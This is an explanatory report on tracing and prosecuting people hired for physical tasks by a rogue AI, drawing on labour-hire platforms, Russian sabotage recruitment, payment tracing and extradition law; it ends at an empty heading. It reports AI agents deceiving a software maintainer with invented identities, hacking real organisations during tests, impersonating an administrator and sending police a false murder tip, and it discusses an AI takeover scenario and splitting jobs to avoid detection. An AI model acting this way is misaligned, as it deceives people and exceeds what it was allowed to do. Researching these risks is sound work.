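# Arresting and prosecuting people who carry out physical tasks for a rogue AI

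## Why a rogue AI would need hired people, and what has happened so far

A rogue AI is an AI system that its developer and user cannot readily stop and that pursues aims they did not authorise. It can write messages, open accounts, move money and operate machines that someone has already connected to a network, but it needs a robot or a person to collect a registered parcel from a counter, walk into a building or carry computers to another address. A person who does these jobs can be arrested and tried in the ordinary way, while police can seize the computers the AI runs on but cannot charge the software. How far this helps a government restrain the AI depends on whether police find the person, a state is able and willing to make the arrest, a court convicts, and other people take enough notice to turn down the next job.

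*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) argues that AI could cause physical harm by hiring people, without waiting for the advanced robots that much earlier research assumed it would need. An AI agent, meaning a program that plans and carries out many steps with little supervision, needs only a payment card and a login to use a labour-hire platform such as Fiverr or Upwork, where a client posts a task and pays a stranger to do it. The agent can then use the stranger's hands, driving licence and even sense of smell (one of Krook's examples is asking a courier whether the food has gone off).

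"Hired person" here means anyone who does a physical task for an AI, including someone who acts under threat and gets no money. The handler is whoever gives the instructions from a distance, whether human or AI. Most of what is known about such arrangements comes from cases with human handlers, such as those who recruited strangers online for sabotage in Europe.

### What the hired person knows

A courier sent to collect a stolen parcel from a post office may be unwitting, suspecting, knowing or coerced. An unwitting courier thinks it is an ordinary delivery. A suspecting one has noticed that the client pays five times the usual rate and will not give a name, and he wonders about it but goes anyway. A knowing one has read in the instructions that the parcel is stolen. A coerced one goes because the client has threatened to publish his private messages. The first three categories depend on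 what the courier knows and the fourth on why he acts, so a coerced courier may know everything about the parcel or nothing. People can also change category partway through. For example, an unwitting courier can become a suspecting one when the clerk asks something he cannot answer.

These differences matter in court because most serious offences require both an act and a state of mind, called mens rea, which may be intent, knowledge or recklessness depending on the offence. The principal is the person who commits the offence. An accessory helps or encourages the principal. An innocent agent performs the criminal act without the required state of mind, and courts treat the person using him as the principal.

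The innocent-agent rule works well when a guilty human is directing the crime. With a rogue AI there may be no such human, since software is not a legal person and, as Krook notes, cannot have a guilty mind in the legal sense. So if a rogue AI uses an unwitting courier to bring about a crime, there may be nobody a court can convict. On Krook's reading of English law, a court can still convict a knowing courier, even if it could never convict whoever set the task.

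### RentAHuman

The most literal case of AI hiring people is RentAHuman, a labour-hire platform built for AI agents to use. Software engineer Alexander Liteplo created it, according to Qazinform's *AI now hires humans for physical world tasks* (2026). Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (2026) dates its launch to February 2026.

RentAHuman describes a four-step process. The client specifies the task, the place and the proof required, such as a photograph. The client or the client's agent then picks a worker. The worker does the job and sends the proof. Once the client approves, the site releases the payment from escrow. An agent can do all this without opening the web page by connecting through an API (a channel by which one program sends requests to another) or the Model Context Protocol (a standard for giving AI models access to outside tools). The site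 gives collecting a package and inspecting a storefront as examples of errands.

According to early reports, workers were paid in cryptocurrency. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* found that payments ran through ordinary cards and bank transfers instead. Its author, an Iranian lawyer, signed up from Iran and learned that the site's tasks were not available there, so the pool of workers is already limited by country.

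RentAHuman now claims more than 787,000 profiles, but that figure doesn't show how many jobs have been completed. Clients were scarce at the start. The News International's *Rent-a-Human lets AI agents hire people for real world tasks* reported over 81,000 registered workers and about 80 active agents. At launch, The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* described the platform as probably a gimmick.

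*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) provides the most careful measurement, based on all 303 listings publicly visible on 20 February 2026. Of these, 99 (32.7%) were posted through the software channels and the rest through the web page. These figures don't show how many listings came from autonomous AIs, because a person can post through an API or approve each step an agent takes, and a program can use a web browser and be mistaken for a person. Some of the posting looks automatic, such as one account's 20 listings with a median gap of 28 seconds, but a person could do the same with a simple script.

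It is also unclear whether the work gets done. Of the 37 listings marked "completed", 35 showed no worker slot filled. One of the two researchers tried a small task, following an Instagram page, and sent in a screenshot, but the client never accepted the application or paid. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* reports that Reece Rogers, a WIRED reporter, also made no money in two days. One agent offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to the AI company Anthropic on behalf of a startup, and when he hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours.

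Most of the 303 listings were not for physical tasks, and only 14 required a worker to be in a particular place. The errands that Mehta and Deshkumar describe include taking location-tagged photographs of a glacier for $10, and finding a named person in San Francisco and making contact in person. The median price across the site was $25 per worker.

The site's data labelled the client as human in 300 of the 303 listings, including every listing posted through the software channels. Workers therefore could not reliably tell whether a person or an AI was paying them. Someone hired by a rogue AI through such a platform would quite likely never learn that the handler was an AI, and would have to judge the job by its content alone.

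None of this makes RentAHuman a case of rogue AI, because where agents did post the tasks, they seem mostly to have been working for the people who set them up. Krook quotes an agent's listing for someone to hand a cold Pepsi to "my human David" outside a club in Barcelona. The platform is evidence that this way of hiring people exists and costs little to use, but it is weak evidence that anyone can yet rely on it to get things done.

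### Agents that acted on people without authorisation

Better evidence that an agent may try to use people on its own initiative came in summer 2026 from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI ran a computer-security exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two.

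In the most serious case, an agent used several invented identities to press the maintainer of a public software project, who decides which changes go in, to approve a malicious change. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm. The activity began on 25 July, and AISI shut down every run within an hour of the security alert on 28 July.

The agent sought a person's cooperation by deception without being told to. That behaviour is relevant to hired people, but much else about the case differs from hiring someone. The agent offered no wage, the maintainer did not have to go anywhere, and maintainers are expected to be suspicious of strangers' code, whereas most couriers do not treat parcels with suspicion. The test conditions were also unusual. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters, and it had not told the agents to leave outsiders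 alone. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt also gave the agent the false impression that it could not solve the task within the intended limits, although agents misbehaved in some correctly configured runs too. AISI cannot yet say how far the agent treated the exercise as fictional.

Some people object to calling any of this "rogue". Glyn Moody, in Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026), considers the word an unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes good headlines but hinders understanding. AISI's account gives him a fair amount of support. The agent was trying to complete the task AISI had set, and AISI could stop it once somebody looked. By the definition at the start of this section, it was not a rogue AI, because it used unauthorised means to pursue an authorised aim. Moody lists the episode among three in which agents evaded containment, though AISI says that no agent escaped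 its test environment. In the other two, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and took over an old German-language wiki, where they posed as its administrator.

A courier gets the same message whether the agent behind it has an aim of its own or is pursuing a user's aim by means the user never approved. The difference matters more to an investigator. If the agent is merely overzealous in serving a user, police can question its user and operator and demand their records. A rogue AI in the strict sense, with its own aim, may be running where neither can help.

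No prosecutor appears to have charged anyone yet for physical work done for a rogue AI. Krook has to reason from invented scenarios, and JURIST raises the question of criminal responsibility but has no case that answers it. AISI's incident involved no hired person. The closest case in Krook's paper is the 2023 sentencing of Jaswant Singh Chail, who had entered the grounds of a royal residence with a crossbow after telling a chatbot companion that he meant to kill the Queen. The chatbot had encouraged him, and the judge found that this was part of the reason he went ahead. But the plan was Chail's, and the chatbot neither hired him nor gave him a task.

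### Whether hired people are a weak point

In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gives an influential account of why AIs would want human help. He imagines a very large number of AIs, each about as able as a person working remotely, that coordinate against humanity. People could switch off or attack the servers the AIs run on, so the AIs would need premises that are safe from shutdown. They could recruit human allies, through deception, threats or sincere promises of good treatment later, to rent servers and acquire property. Humans would own the property on paper, and Karnofsky thinks the authorities could find it very hard to detect the danger.

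These allies can also be seen as a weakness, although Karnofsky counts them as a strength. Each one is physically present in a country with police. An ally can lose his nerve, boast, make a mistake or go to the authorities, and a plan that needs him to unlock a warehouse fails if he is in jail that day. He also knows details, such as addresses and account numbers, that would otherwise exist only in messages the AI can delete.

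AISI's incident is about the closest thing to a test of this view, and it only partly supports it. People did stop the attempt. The maintainer refused the change, and a member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in an isolated environment. But AISI also says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably have stopped a more capable agent. Other people might have gone along with it. An AI that can easily approach hundreds of candidates doesn't need most of them to agree, though each approach is also a chance for someone to report it.

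A capable AI might avoid the problem by using lawful contractors whom the police have no reason to stop. JURIST describes how someone could use an AI agent this way to learn a person's daily movements. The agent splits the job into errands for different workers. One confirms what time someone leaves a building, another photographs an address in the afternoon, and a third notes which car is parked outside at night. Each worker reports one ordinary fact, and only the agent and whoever instructed it see all the facts together. Lawful contractors could also do much of what Karnofsky's AIs would need. Electricians wire server rooms and hauliers deliver computers every day, and an officer who stopped the van would find nothing suspicious.

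The platform might notice tasks that the police cannot. Mehta and Deshkumar tested seven simple screening rules on their 303 listings and flagged 52, with one false positive. The rules looked for crude signs, such as requests to create accounts in bulk or to continue the conversation on Telegram, so they would miss an errand worded as ordinary work.

A rogue AI might be able to house and power its servers using only lawful labour, but theft or sabotage requires someone to break the law. Splitting the job hides its purpose from most of the workers, yet someone still has to perform the unlawful part, and police can arrest that person even if he does not understand what he is part of. The AI could probably replace an errand-runner paid $25 within days. It could not replace someone who holds the lease, the keys and the bank account that quickly, so arresting that person would do the most damage,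 provided that police can connect him to the plan.

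## How police trace people recruited online by someone they never meet

Police usually connect a hired person to a plan by working backwards from something that has burned, exploded or gone missing. The closest record of how they do this comes from sabotage cases in Europe. Since Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, its intelligence services have used strangers to set fires, photograph railways and paint slogans in countries that support Ukraine. Officials call many of these people disposable agents. A handler recruits them online for one or a few jobs, usually for money, and does nothing to protect them afterwards. The handler is human, but the recruit often sees only an account on a messaging app, and someone hired by an AI would see much the same.

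### The people police have identified

The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, and the think tank GLOBSEC maintain a dataset of these cases. They add incidents, including foiled plots, that are public and that they can confidently attribute to Russia. Their first report, ICCT's *Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus*, covers incidents up to the summer of 2025. The update, ICCT's *More of the Same. Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026), adds 41 incidents and 41 perpetrators, bringing the totals to 172 perpetrators and 151 incidents between February 2022 and February 2026.

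About 95% of the 172 people had no formal affiliation with Russian intelligence. Forty-four (26%) had a criminal record, for anything from petty offences to murder. Around half lived outside the country they targeted and travelled there for the job. Eleven were under 18. The largest group had roots in the former Soviet Union, most often in Ukraine, and many of these people were refugees, unemployed or in debt. Only 26 people (15%) were clearly pro-Kremlin, and all but one of them knew they were working for Russian intelligence, while many of the others did not. Roughly 90% acted with at least one other person, contrary to the common picture of a lone recruit used once.

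All of these figures cover only people who were identified, so they don't give an arrest rate. Nobody knows how many people took such jobs in total. Dividing the 172 people by the 151 incidents doesn't give a rate either, because one group of 11 Serbians accounts for several incidents and other incidents have no known perpetrator. Some of those identified are still free, including the men who blew up railway tracks in eastern Poland in November 2025 and went straight back to Belarus.

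The profile may also be skewed. Any accomplice can give a recruit away, and police may already have the fingerprints of someone with a criminal record, so recruits who work in groups or have records are probably easier to find than a first-time offender working alone. The true share of lone recruits could therefore be well above 10%. Recruits who travel from abroad may also be underrepresented, since ICCT thinks that using them lowers the chance of capture. An unsolved arson will usually be missing from the dataset even if a Russian handler paid for it, because without a suspect there is often little to link it to Russia.

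Cases also take a long time to surface, and many become public only when an investigation ends. Of the 41 newly recorded incidents, 29 were older ones that the researchers had missed the first time, including 20 from 2024. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, reports that the first report also warned that the number of foiled plots could be much higher because intelligence services keep them secret.

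To show how much may be missing, ICCT points to Germany, where authorities recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025 and rarely identified the perpetrators. The dataset has only 15 German incidents over four years, but much of the difference probably has nothing to do with Russia. Clean Energy Wire's *German police records hundreds of sabotage acts against critical infrastructure including energy* (2026), which puts the count at 321, says that only some of the cases have been linked to Russian interference. According to osna.fm's *Germany Faces Surging Critical‑Infrastructure Sabotage, Majority Linked to Ultra‑Left Militants*, concrete evidence often leads investigators to the far left. The interior ministry of North Rhine-Westphalia attributes 425 of the 445 attacks on its electricity network since 2019 to left-wing perpetrators. Police may be able to attribute an attack to a political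 scene without naming a person, for instance from a letter claiming responsibility. They have logged another 165 suspected cases so far in 2026, according to Hromadske's *Germany records 165 suspected sabotage cases and more than 1,000 suspicious drones* (2026). The German numbers are good evidence that most suspected sabotage goes unsolved, but we can infer little from them about how many hired saboteurs police catch.

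### From the act to a suspect

Police draw on several kinds of record to get from an act to a person, and they need a different legal power for each. The details vary by country, but in Europe and North America the pattern is roughly this:

| Source | What police can learn | Who holds it | Power usually needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene and witnesses | Time, method, remains of a device, fingerprints, DNA | Owners, bystanders, fire investigators | Owner's consent or a search warrant |
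| Cameras and vehicles | Faces, routes, number plates, names of hirers | Shops, transport operators, hire firms, vehicle registers | Often consent, otherwise an order to hand over records |
| Phones | Past locations, contacts, messages | Network operators, the suspect | An order or warrant for the operator's records, and a power to seize and search the device |
| Payments | Transfers, and the name behind an account | Public ledgers, exchanges, banks | None for a public ledger; a formal request or court order for customer records |
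| Platforms | Sign-up details, connection addresses, sometimes messages | Messaging apps, labour-hire platforms | A court order or similar, often a warrant for message content |
| Associates | Names, shared chats, who organised the job | Other suspects and their devices | Grounds to arrest each person, who may stay silent |
| The handler | The person, state or system behind the account | Intelligence services, foreign governments, AI providers | Foreign cooperation, or an order to the provider |

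Police can establish the time and place of a fire or explosion, and it often leaves pieces of the device behind. With a parcel bomb, they can also trace the parcel's route. In summer 2024, packages exploded at DHL courier depots in Leipzig, Warsaw and Birmingham, and all of them had come from Lithuania, according to *Responding to Russian Sabotage Financing*, a paper by the British defence and security think tank RUSI. The paper is based on a workshop in Warsaw in November 2025 and on interviews with firms that trace cryptocurrency. It does not name the participants, so outsiders cannot check many of the details.

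Police may look no further than the scene if the damage looks like an accident or ordinary vandalism. RUSI reports that low-level recruits often face prosecution only for the visible offence, such as arson, and not for their part in a larger operation. An accident can also be mistaken for sabotage. A recruiting advert on Telegram, the messaging app that handlers use most, showed clips of industrial fires in Romania and claimed that pro-Russian saboteurs had set them. OCCRP's *‘Make a Molotov Cocktail’* (2024) recounts how journalists found that all the clips came from earlier, unrelated accidents.

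Some investigations start before any damage occurs. Estonia's security service, KAPO, told OCCRP that it monitors recruitment on Telegram and pays special attention to people active there. Polish authorities have stopped many arson plots before anyone lit a fire. After the railway explosion, the Polish government announced an app for reporting suspicious activity.

Camera footage can show police what a suspect looks like. In Paris, surveillance cameras filmed a 40-year-old Russian man putting pro-Russian posters on the Arc de Triomphe, and French authorities arrested him and two others in an investigation of the association he reported to. Footage is less useful if the suspect flew in the day before and has already left, as around half the people in the ICCT dataset did. A ticket, hotel booking or car rental may then give investigators a name, but they have to request the footage and records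 before companies delete them.

Recruits also film themselves, because the handler wants proof. Telegram channels with Russian backing offered UK residents £100 for videos of vandalism against mosques, and clients on RentAHuman ask for similar proof. A handler who cannot visit the site, as an AI never can, has little choice but to rely on such proof or send someone else to look. After two attempted arsons in Lithuania in September 2024, a network working for the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, sent a Cuban citizen to assess the damage, which gave police one more person to find.

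The recruit's phone usually provides the most evidence. The network operator can show which masts it connected to on the night of the fire. In the United States, the Supreme Court held in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) that police generally need a warrant for that kind of location history. The messages on the phone may show what the recruit agreed to do. Reporters from OCCRP and partner outlets saw what such messages can contain when they wrote to the recruiter behind the Telegram advert as "Valeri Ivanov", an invented 26-year-old Estonian land surveyor. The recruiter asked for his name, date and place of birth, current location and a photograph of his identity document. He also asked whether Ivanov understood how serious the work was, then offered him a choice of targets and $10,000 per mission.

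If police found an exchange like that on a real suspect's phone, they would have the offer, the price and good evidence that he was a knowing recruit. They would have much less on the recruiter, who had given only an account name. The case of Serhiy S., a Ukrainian refugee whom a Polish court convicted of planning arson in Wrocław, is similar. RFE/RL reports that he admitted agreeing to start a fire for money, but that he had made the agreement with an unknown person he had dealt with only online.

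### Following the payment

Payments can link recruits who have never met. Bitcoin and most other cryptocurrencies record every transfer on a blockchain, a ledger that anyone can read. It lists wallets, which work roughly like account numbers, but not their owners' names. An investigator who knows a recruit's wallet can trace the payments back from wallet to wallet without a court order. When the trail reaches a business that knows who its customer is, such as an exchange, the investigator needs a court order to get the name.

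RUSI describes the case of Laken Pavan, a Canadian teenager who took on reconnaissance work in Poland in 2024 and received roughly $600 in Bitcoin. Analysts followed the coins back to a mining pool, in which thousands of people combine their computers to earn new bitcoins and share the proceeds. Because a pool mixes everyone's contributions, the analysts could not tell who had supplied the money. Investigators believe his recruiter worked for the FSB, Russia's security service, but the payment doesn't prove it. Pavan's end of the transfer was easier to follow. He was staying in Denmark and had to travel to Poland, which reportedly has more than 200 crypto exchange desks, to turn the coins into cash at a counter, where a clerk may have remembered him.

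In the other case, three saboteurs in Europe each received around $1,000 in USDT, a digital token that tracks the US dollar. All three payments came from a single broker's wallet, and analysts traced the money further back to one source, probably a broker in Ukraine who turns cash into cryptocurrency. RUSI thinks a pattern like this could let police identify saboteurs while an operation is still under way. Once police know which wallet paid one recruit, they can list the other wallets it has paid and ask exchanges who owns them. A broker may well have ordinary customers too, so a payment from his wallet is only a lead.

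Tracing has mostly worked after an arrest, because that is typically when authorities learn which wallets a handler uses. It therefore helps more with the second recruit than with the first. Neither case involved any special effort to disguise the transfers, which RUSI takes as a sign that Russian handlers care more about speed than about protecting the people they pay.

RUSI considers the most vulnerable point to be where the recruit changes cryptocurrency into cash. Regulated exchanges have to identify their customers, but many informal desks ask for little or no identification, and the trail often ends there. To map these desks, investigators must visit each one and record its wallet addresses, which can change at any time. One workshop participant knew of 15 operators on a single street in Toronto. RUSI suggests regulators could require desks to keep fixed or auditable wallet identifiers.

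Besides cryptocurrency, investigators have found payments through the bank accounts of intermediaries who seemed to have respectable professions, and cash that couriers carried across borders. The 18-year-old who set fire to an IKEA shop in Vilnius in 2024 was paid with a used car. Bank records are better evidence than a wallet address because the account normally has a name on it, but they take time to get. RUSI describes a "speed gap" between how fast money moves and how fast investigators can get records, especially from abroad, and adds that some investigators see financial analysis as a delay.

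### Platforms, associates and the handler

A platform may have information about the handler that the recruit lacks, such as his IP address, the device he used and the other people he wrote to. Whether police get this information depends largely on the company. Telegram has historically faced less regulatory pressure than Facebook or X. In September 2024, on the day journalists sent Telegram their findings, its founder Pavel Durov announced that the company had updated its policies to make clear that it would share data with authorities in response to valid legal requests. Telegram also told OCCRP that no EU authority had ever reported the recruiting channels to it through the official route, so governments may share some of the blame.

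The EU places its strictest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the bloc. Telegram reports 41 million, but RUSI cites experts who put the real figure nearer 75 million. ICDS (2025), an Estonian defence research centre, calls for more scrutiny of Telegram because it accounts for the vast majority of online recruitment. Even a fully cooperative platform can only hand over the data it has, which may be an account with a false name and a connection from a country that will not help police.

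Tracing a suspect's associates often works better, because each arrest can give police another phone and another person to question. In Latvia, prosecutors charged four people over a group that set fire to a company in autumn 2023 and scouted other targets. Police detained three of them in spring 2025, and the fourth was already in prison for something else. The Lithuanian arson network included a man from Spain and another with dual Spanish and Colombian citizenship, a Russian and a Belarusian who made the second attempt, and a Colombian intermediary whose wider circle had carried out sabotage in other countries. A joint team from several countries investigated 15 people over the parcels that left Vilnius.

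Handlers make recruits easier to trace when they encourage them to work in groups. When Ivanov said he was working alone, the recruiter was disappointed and told him that a group could do more. Friends also play a large part in bringing in younger recruits, according to ICCT, so police who find one teenager can look at the people he knows. Arrests tend to stop short of the organiser. Serbian police arrested 11 people over pig heads left outside mosques in and around Paris, but a twelfth Serbian, who had reportedly trained them, remained at large.

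Police seldom reach the handler by following the recruit's trail. Dieter S., a German-Russian national whom a Munich court convicted in October 2025, is a partial exception. Prosecutors alleged that his contact was a Russian agent he had met while fighting for a separatist group in eastern Ukraine, so police had a shared history to investigate. Most recruits have no such history with their handler. A source in a German security agency told OCCRP that recruits often don't know whether they are working for organised crime or a secret service, because there are so many middlemen. Roman Kostenko, a colonel in Ukraine's main security agency, told RFE/RL that recruits may not even know which country they are working for.

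When governments blame Russia, they often rely on intelligence they don't publish. In several of the cases OCCRP reviewed, officials had given no specific evidence of Russian involvement. Some of the firmer evidence came from documents obtained by the Dossier Center, a Russian investigative outlet, about a GRU unit that recruited saboteurs through social media. Without agents or leaks of that kind, investigators would often have found only a username.

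### When the handler is an AI

Most of this process doesn't depend on what the handler is. A courier who sets fire to a warehouse passes cameras and carries a phone whether the order came from an AI or the GRU. The differences are at the beginning and the end of the investigation.

Police may have no crime scene to start from. If an AI splits a job into lawful errands, as in JURIST's example of workers who each note one fact about someone's day, nobody has a reason to call the police. Officers do sometimes act on suspicious behaviour alone. The suspected cases that Germany's federal police, the BKA (2025), are handling include photography, filming and drone flights, but these involve military sites, arms companies and critical infrastructure, where people are already on guard. A stranger photographing a parked car outside a block of flats would attract much less attention.

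Victims may not notice online intrusions either. *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations during tests, and that two of the organisations had not noticed. Police who waited for a complaint would have missed those two intrusions.

If one of the errands leads to a visible crime, police may find the other errands easier to reconstruct than those in a Russian operation. Unwitting workers have no reason to hide what they did or delete their messages. A labour-hire platform also keeps the task, the worker's account, the proof of completion and the payment in one place, whereas a handler on Telegram spreads them over several services. Police would still need to realise that the errands were connected, which an individual worker could not tell them.

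Police who trace the handler may find nobody to arrest. Suppose investigators trace the handler's messages to a rented server, and the hosting company gives them the customer's name and the card used to pay. If the AI was pursuing its own aims, the customer may be someone whose card was stolen, or another hired person who rents servers on instruction and knows nothing about the courier. The courier may never have known that he was dealing with a machine, so investigators might not realise it either, and could spend months looking for a human handler.

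The AI, on the other hand, may have left a fuller record than any human handler would. When a model runs on a company's servers, the company can store all its inputs and outputs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the company found the three break-ins by reviewing stored transcripts. It reviewed 141,006 test runs, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*. In a case against a hired person, a similar log could contain every message to every other hired person and the steps that connect them. Police almost never get this from a human handler, because he keeps much of the plan in his head.

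Finding the right log is harder than storing it. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reported that Anthropic's first review missed a batch of transcripts. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, a wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts found a fourth break-in from January 2026, which the company did not discover until August. Anthropic had kept the record for about seven months, but nobody had known to look for it. Police who already had a courier's phone could give the company exact messages and times to search for, which would make the right log easier to find. Anthropic was also searching records of internal tests, and a company may keep less of what its customers' agents do.

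Police would probably have to compel the company to hand over the logs. In September 2026 Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, told Anthropic that it had failed to release logs he had asked for after the break-ins (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). A congressman's letter doesn't have the force of a warrant, so this doesn't show that Anthropic would resist a court. A bigger problem is that a rogue AI might run on computers that it or an accomplice controls, in which case no company would have logs to hand over. The only copy would be on those computers, which police would have to find and seize before anyone wiped them.

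### The false tip in Philadelphia

Investigators often get their first lead from the public, and AI agents can now submit tips through the same online forms. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, sent an invented tip about an unsolved murder to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a Philadelphia police tip site. This is the first known case of its kind, according to The Standard's *Anthropic discloses fake tip to police among new rogue AI incidents*.

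Anthropic had set the model to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and then carry them out. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit forms. The model wrote that it remembered seeing someone near the scene who matched the description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that the page contained no description of a perpetrator. The model also asked the police to get in touch but left the name and contact fields blank, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*.

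The site flagged the message as spam, and it never reached investigators. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. It told the police on 7 October, a date also given in CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). It met them the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. The police only then found the tip in their own records, according to Anderson's *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic published its account on 9 October.

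The model was not a rogue AI in this report's sense. It had no evident stake in the murder case and was carrying out a poorly limited version of what Anthropic had asked. But police can't tell from a tip form whether a submission like this is a deliberate attempt to mislead them. A rogue AI might have a motive to submit a misleading tip, for example to draw attention away from a courier or to implicate an innocent person.

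The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that police did not explain why their filter caught the tip. How worried they should be depends partly on the reason. The blank contact fields may have been enough, and if so, a more careful message would have reached the people who vet tips. The department told The Pulse of NH that a person reviews every tip before anyone follows it up, and that investigators treat a tip as a lead and look for corroboration. That is a good defence against a single false tip, and one vague message about an old case would probably not have got far.

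The filter is a weaker defence against large numbers of tips. A few hundred plausible messages about a recent fire would take up investigators' time while camera footage is still available, even if they ended up believing none of them. The police could tighten the filter, but they would lose some genuine tips, particularly anonymous ones from people who are afraid of the person they are reporting, who may well include a hired person's neighbour or a courier who suspects something.

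The criminal law offers little help here. Pennsylvania makes it an offence to give police supposed information about a crime while knowing you have none, but The Standard points out that the statute refers to "a person", and apparently no person knew the information was false. On 9 October, US officials said they now require AI companies to notify affected parties of incidents involving their models. That should shorten the wait when a company has the transcript and knows to look for it. If the AI runs outside any company's control, there will be nobody to notify the police, who will have to spot the false tip themselves.

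## Why arrest depends on the state where the person is

Police who have identified a hired person can usually arrest him if he is still in their own country. If he has crossed a border, they need help from the state he is now in, the host state. A state can pass laws about what people do abroad, but its power to arrest, search and detain, which lawyers call enforcement jurisdiction, normally ends at its border. Poland, for example, can make it a crime for someone in Minsk to plan an explosion on a Polish railway, and a Polish court can try the planner if he ever comes before it, but Polish officers may not go to Minsk and arrest him.

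The usual authority for this is the 1927 Lotus judgment of the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice. A French steamer, the Lotus, had collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas, killing eight Turks. When the Lotus docked in Constantinople, the Turkish authorities arrested and tried the French officer who had been on watch, Lieutenant Demons. France objected that Turkey had no right to try him for something he did aboard a French ship. The judges split evenly, and the president's casting vote decided the case for Turkey.

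In the same judgment, the court held that a state may not exercise its power in any form on another state's territory unless a treaty or custom permits it. The rule follows from the court's starting point, the independence of states. If French police could make arrests in Constantinople, two governments could use force on people there, who would have no agreed way to tell which one to obey. Later treaties reversed the outcome for ship collisions but did not change the rule about arrests abroad.

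Turkey could arrest Demons because he had sailed into a Turkish port. If the Lotus had turned back to France, Turkey could still have charged him, but it would have had to ask France to hand him over.

### What companies, guards and Interpol can do

Several organisations could interfere with a rogue AI's plans sooner than the police, and many of them work across borders. Their powers vary by country and contract, but this is roughly what they amount to:

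| Actor | What it can do | Power over a hired person |
|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Stop running a model, close accounts, search stored transcripts | None |
| Cloud provider | Shut down rented servers, preserve the data on them | None |
| Chip maker | Refuse further sales, say who bought earlier chips | None |
| Network operator | Cut off a connection, supply location records | None |
| Payment firm | Block a transfer, name an account holder | Can withhold his money |
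| Labour-hire platform | Remove a task, warn other workers | Can close his account |
| Private guard | Refuse entry, watch a site | Can hold him briefly if local law allows |
| Foreign police force | Investigate and arrest in its own country | None without the host state's consent |
| Interpol | Pass requests between national police forces | None |

Unlike police, the companies aren't slowed down by borders. A labour-hire platform in California can close the account of a worker in Belarus within minutes. But if a courier already has a stolen parcel, closing his account doesn't recover it. The platform cannot search his flat, hold him overnight or make him appear at a trial.

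The companies can otherwise help mainly by giving the police information. RUSI recommends faster procedures for freezing cryptocurrency wallets, and it wants platforms to report channels that recruit saboteurs to the police unprompted. Both measures would involve the police earlier, but the state where the person is would still have to make the arrest.

A private guard comes closest to having a power of arrest. In England, a civilian may arrest a person who is committing a serious enough offence if, for example, the person would otherwise get away before a police officer could take over. German law lets anyone hold a person caught in the act if that person may flee or cannot be identified. These rules would help a guard who finds a man with a petrol can at the warehouse fence, but they would help much less three weeks later, when the man is at home and there is time to call the police. Either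 way, the guard has to hand him over promptly, and the guard's right to restrain him comes from the law of the state where the man is.

Interpol has no officers who arrest people. It can issue a red notice to ask police in its member countries to find someone and provisionally arrest him until the state that wants him can request his extradition. Each country decides for itself what legal effect a red notice has, and some treat it only as information.

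### Asking another state to hand someone over

Extradition is the formal process by which a host state hands over a person whom another state wants to try or punish. The requesting state sends its evidence or warrant, the host state's police arrest the person, and its courts check whether the request meets the conditions in the host state's law and any treaty. In many countries a minister then makes the final decision. Common grounds for refusal are that the person is a citizen of the host state, that the offence is political, or that the person would not get a fair trial.

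Another common condition is double criminality, which requires the conduct to be a crime in both countries. Arson is a crime practically everywhere, so a request for someone who burned down a warehouse for a rogue AI should meet this condition. But a man who rented server space in his own name and paid the bill on time has probably committed no offence in the host state, even if the servers turn out to be running a rogue AI. A country that made it a crime to help such a system could still have trouble getting him extradited from one that had not.

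Within the EU, the European Arrest Warrant replaces most of this with a simpler procedure between courts. A judge in one member state issues the warrant, a court in the other decides on it within fixed time limits, and no minister has to approve. For 32 categories of serious offence, including terrorism and arson, the court does not normally check double criminality, but it can still refuse the warrant.

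German authorities issued a warrant for Volodymyr Z., a Ukrainian in Poland, over the 2022 explosions that damaged the Nord Stream pipelines in the Baltic Sea. On 17 October 2025, the Regional Court in Warsaw refused to surrender him and released him from detention, according to eucrim's *Extradition for Nord Stream Pipeline Blast*. The court reasoned that any act he had committed would have been part of Ukraine's just defensive war, and so would not have been a crime under Polish law. Courts in other EU countries reached different decisions on German warrants over the same explosions. The warrant made the process quicker, but a Polish court still decided whether Volodymyr Z. would go to Germany.

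### The parcel-bomb investigation

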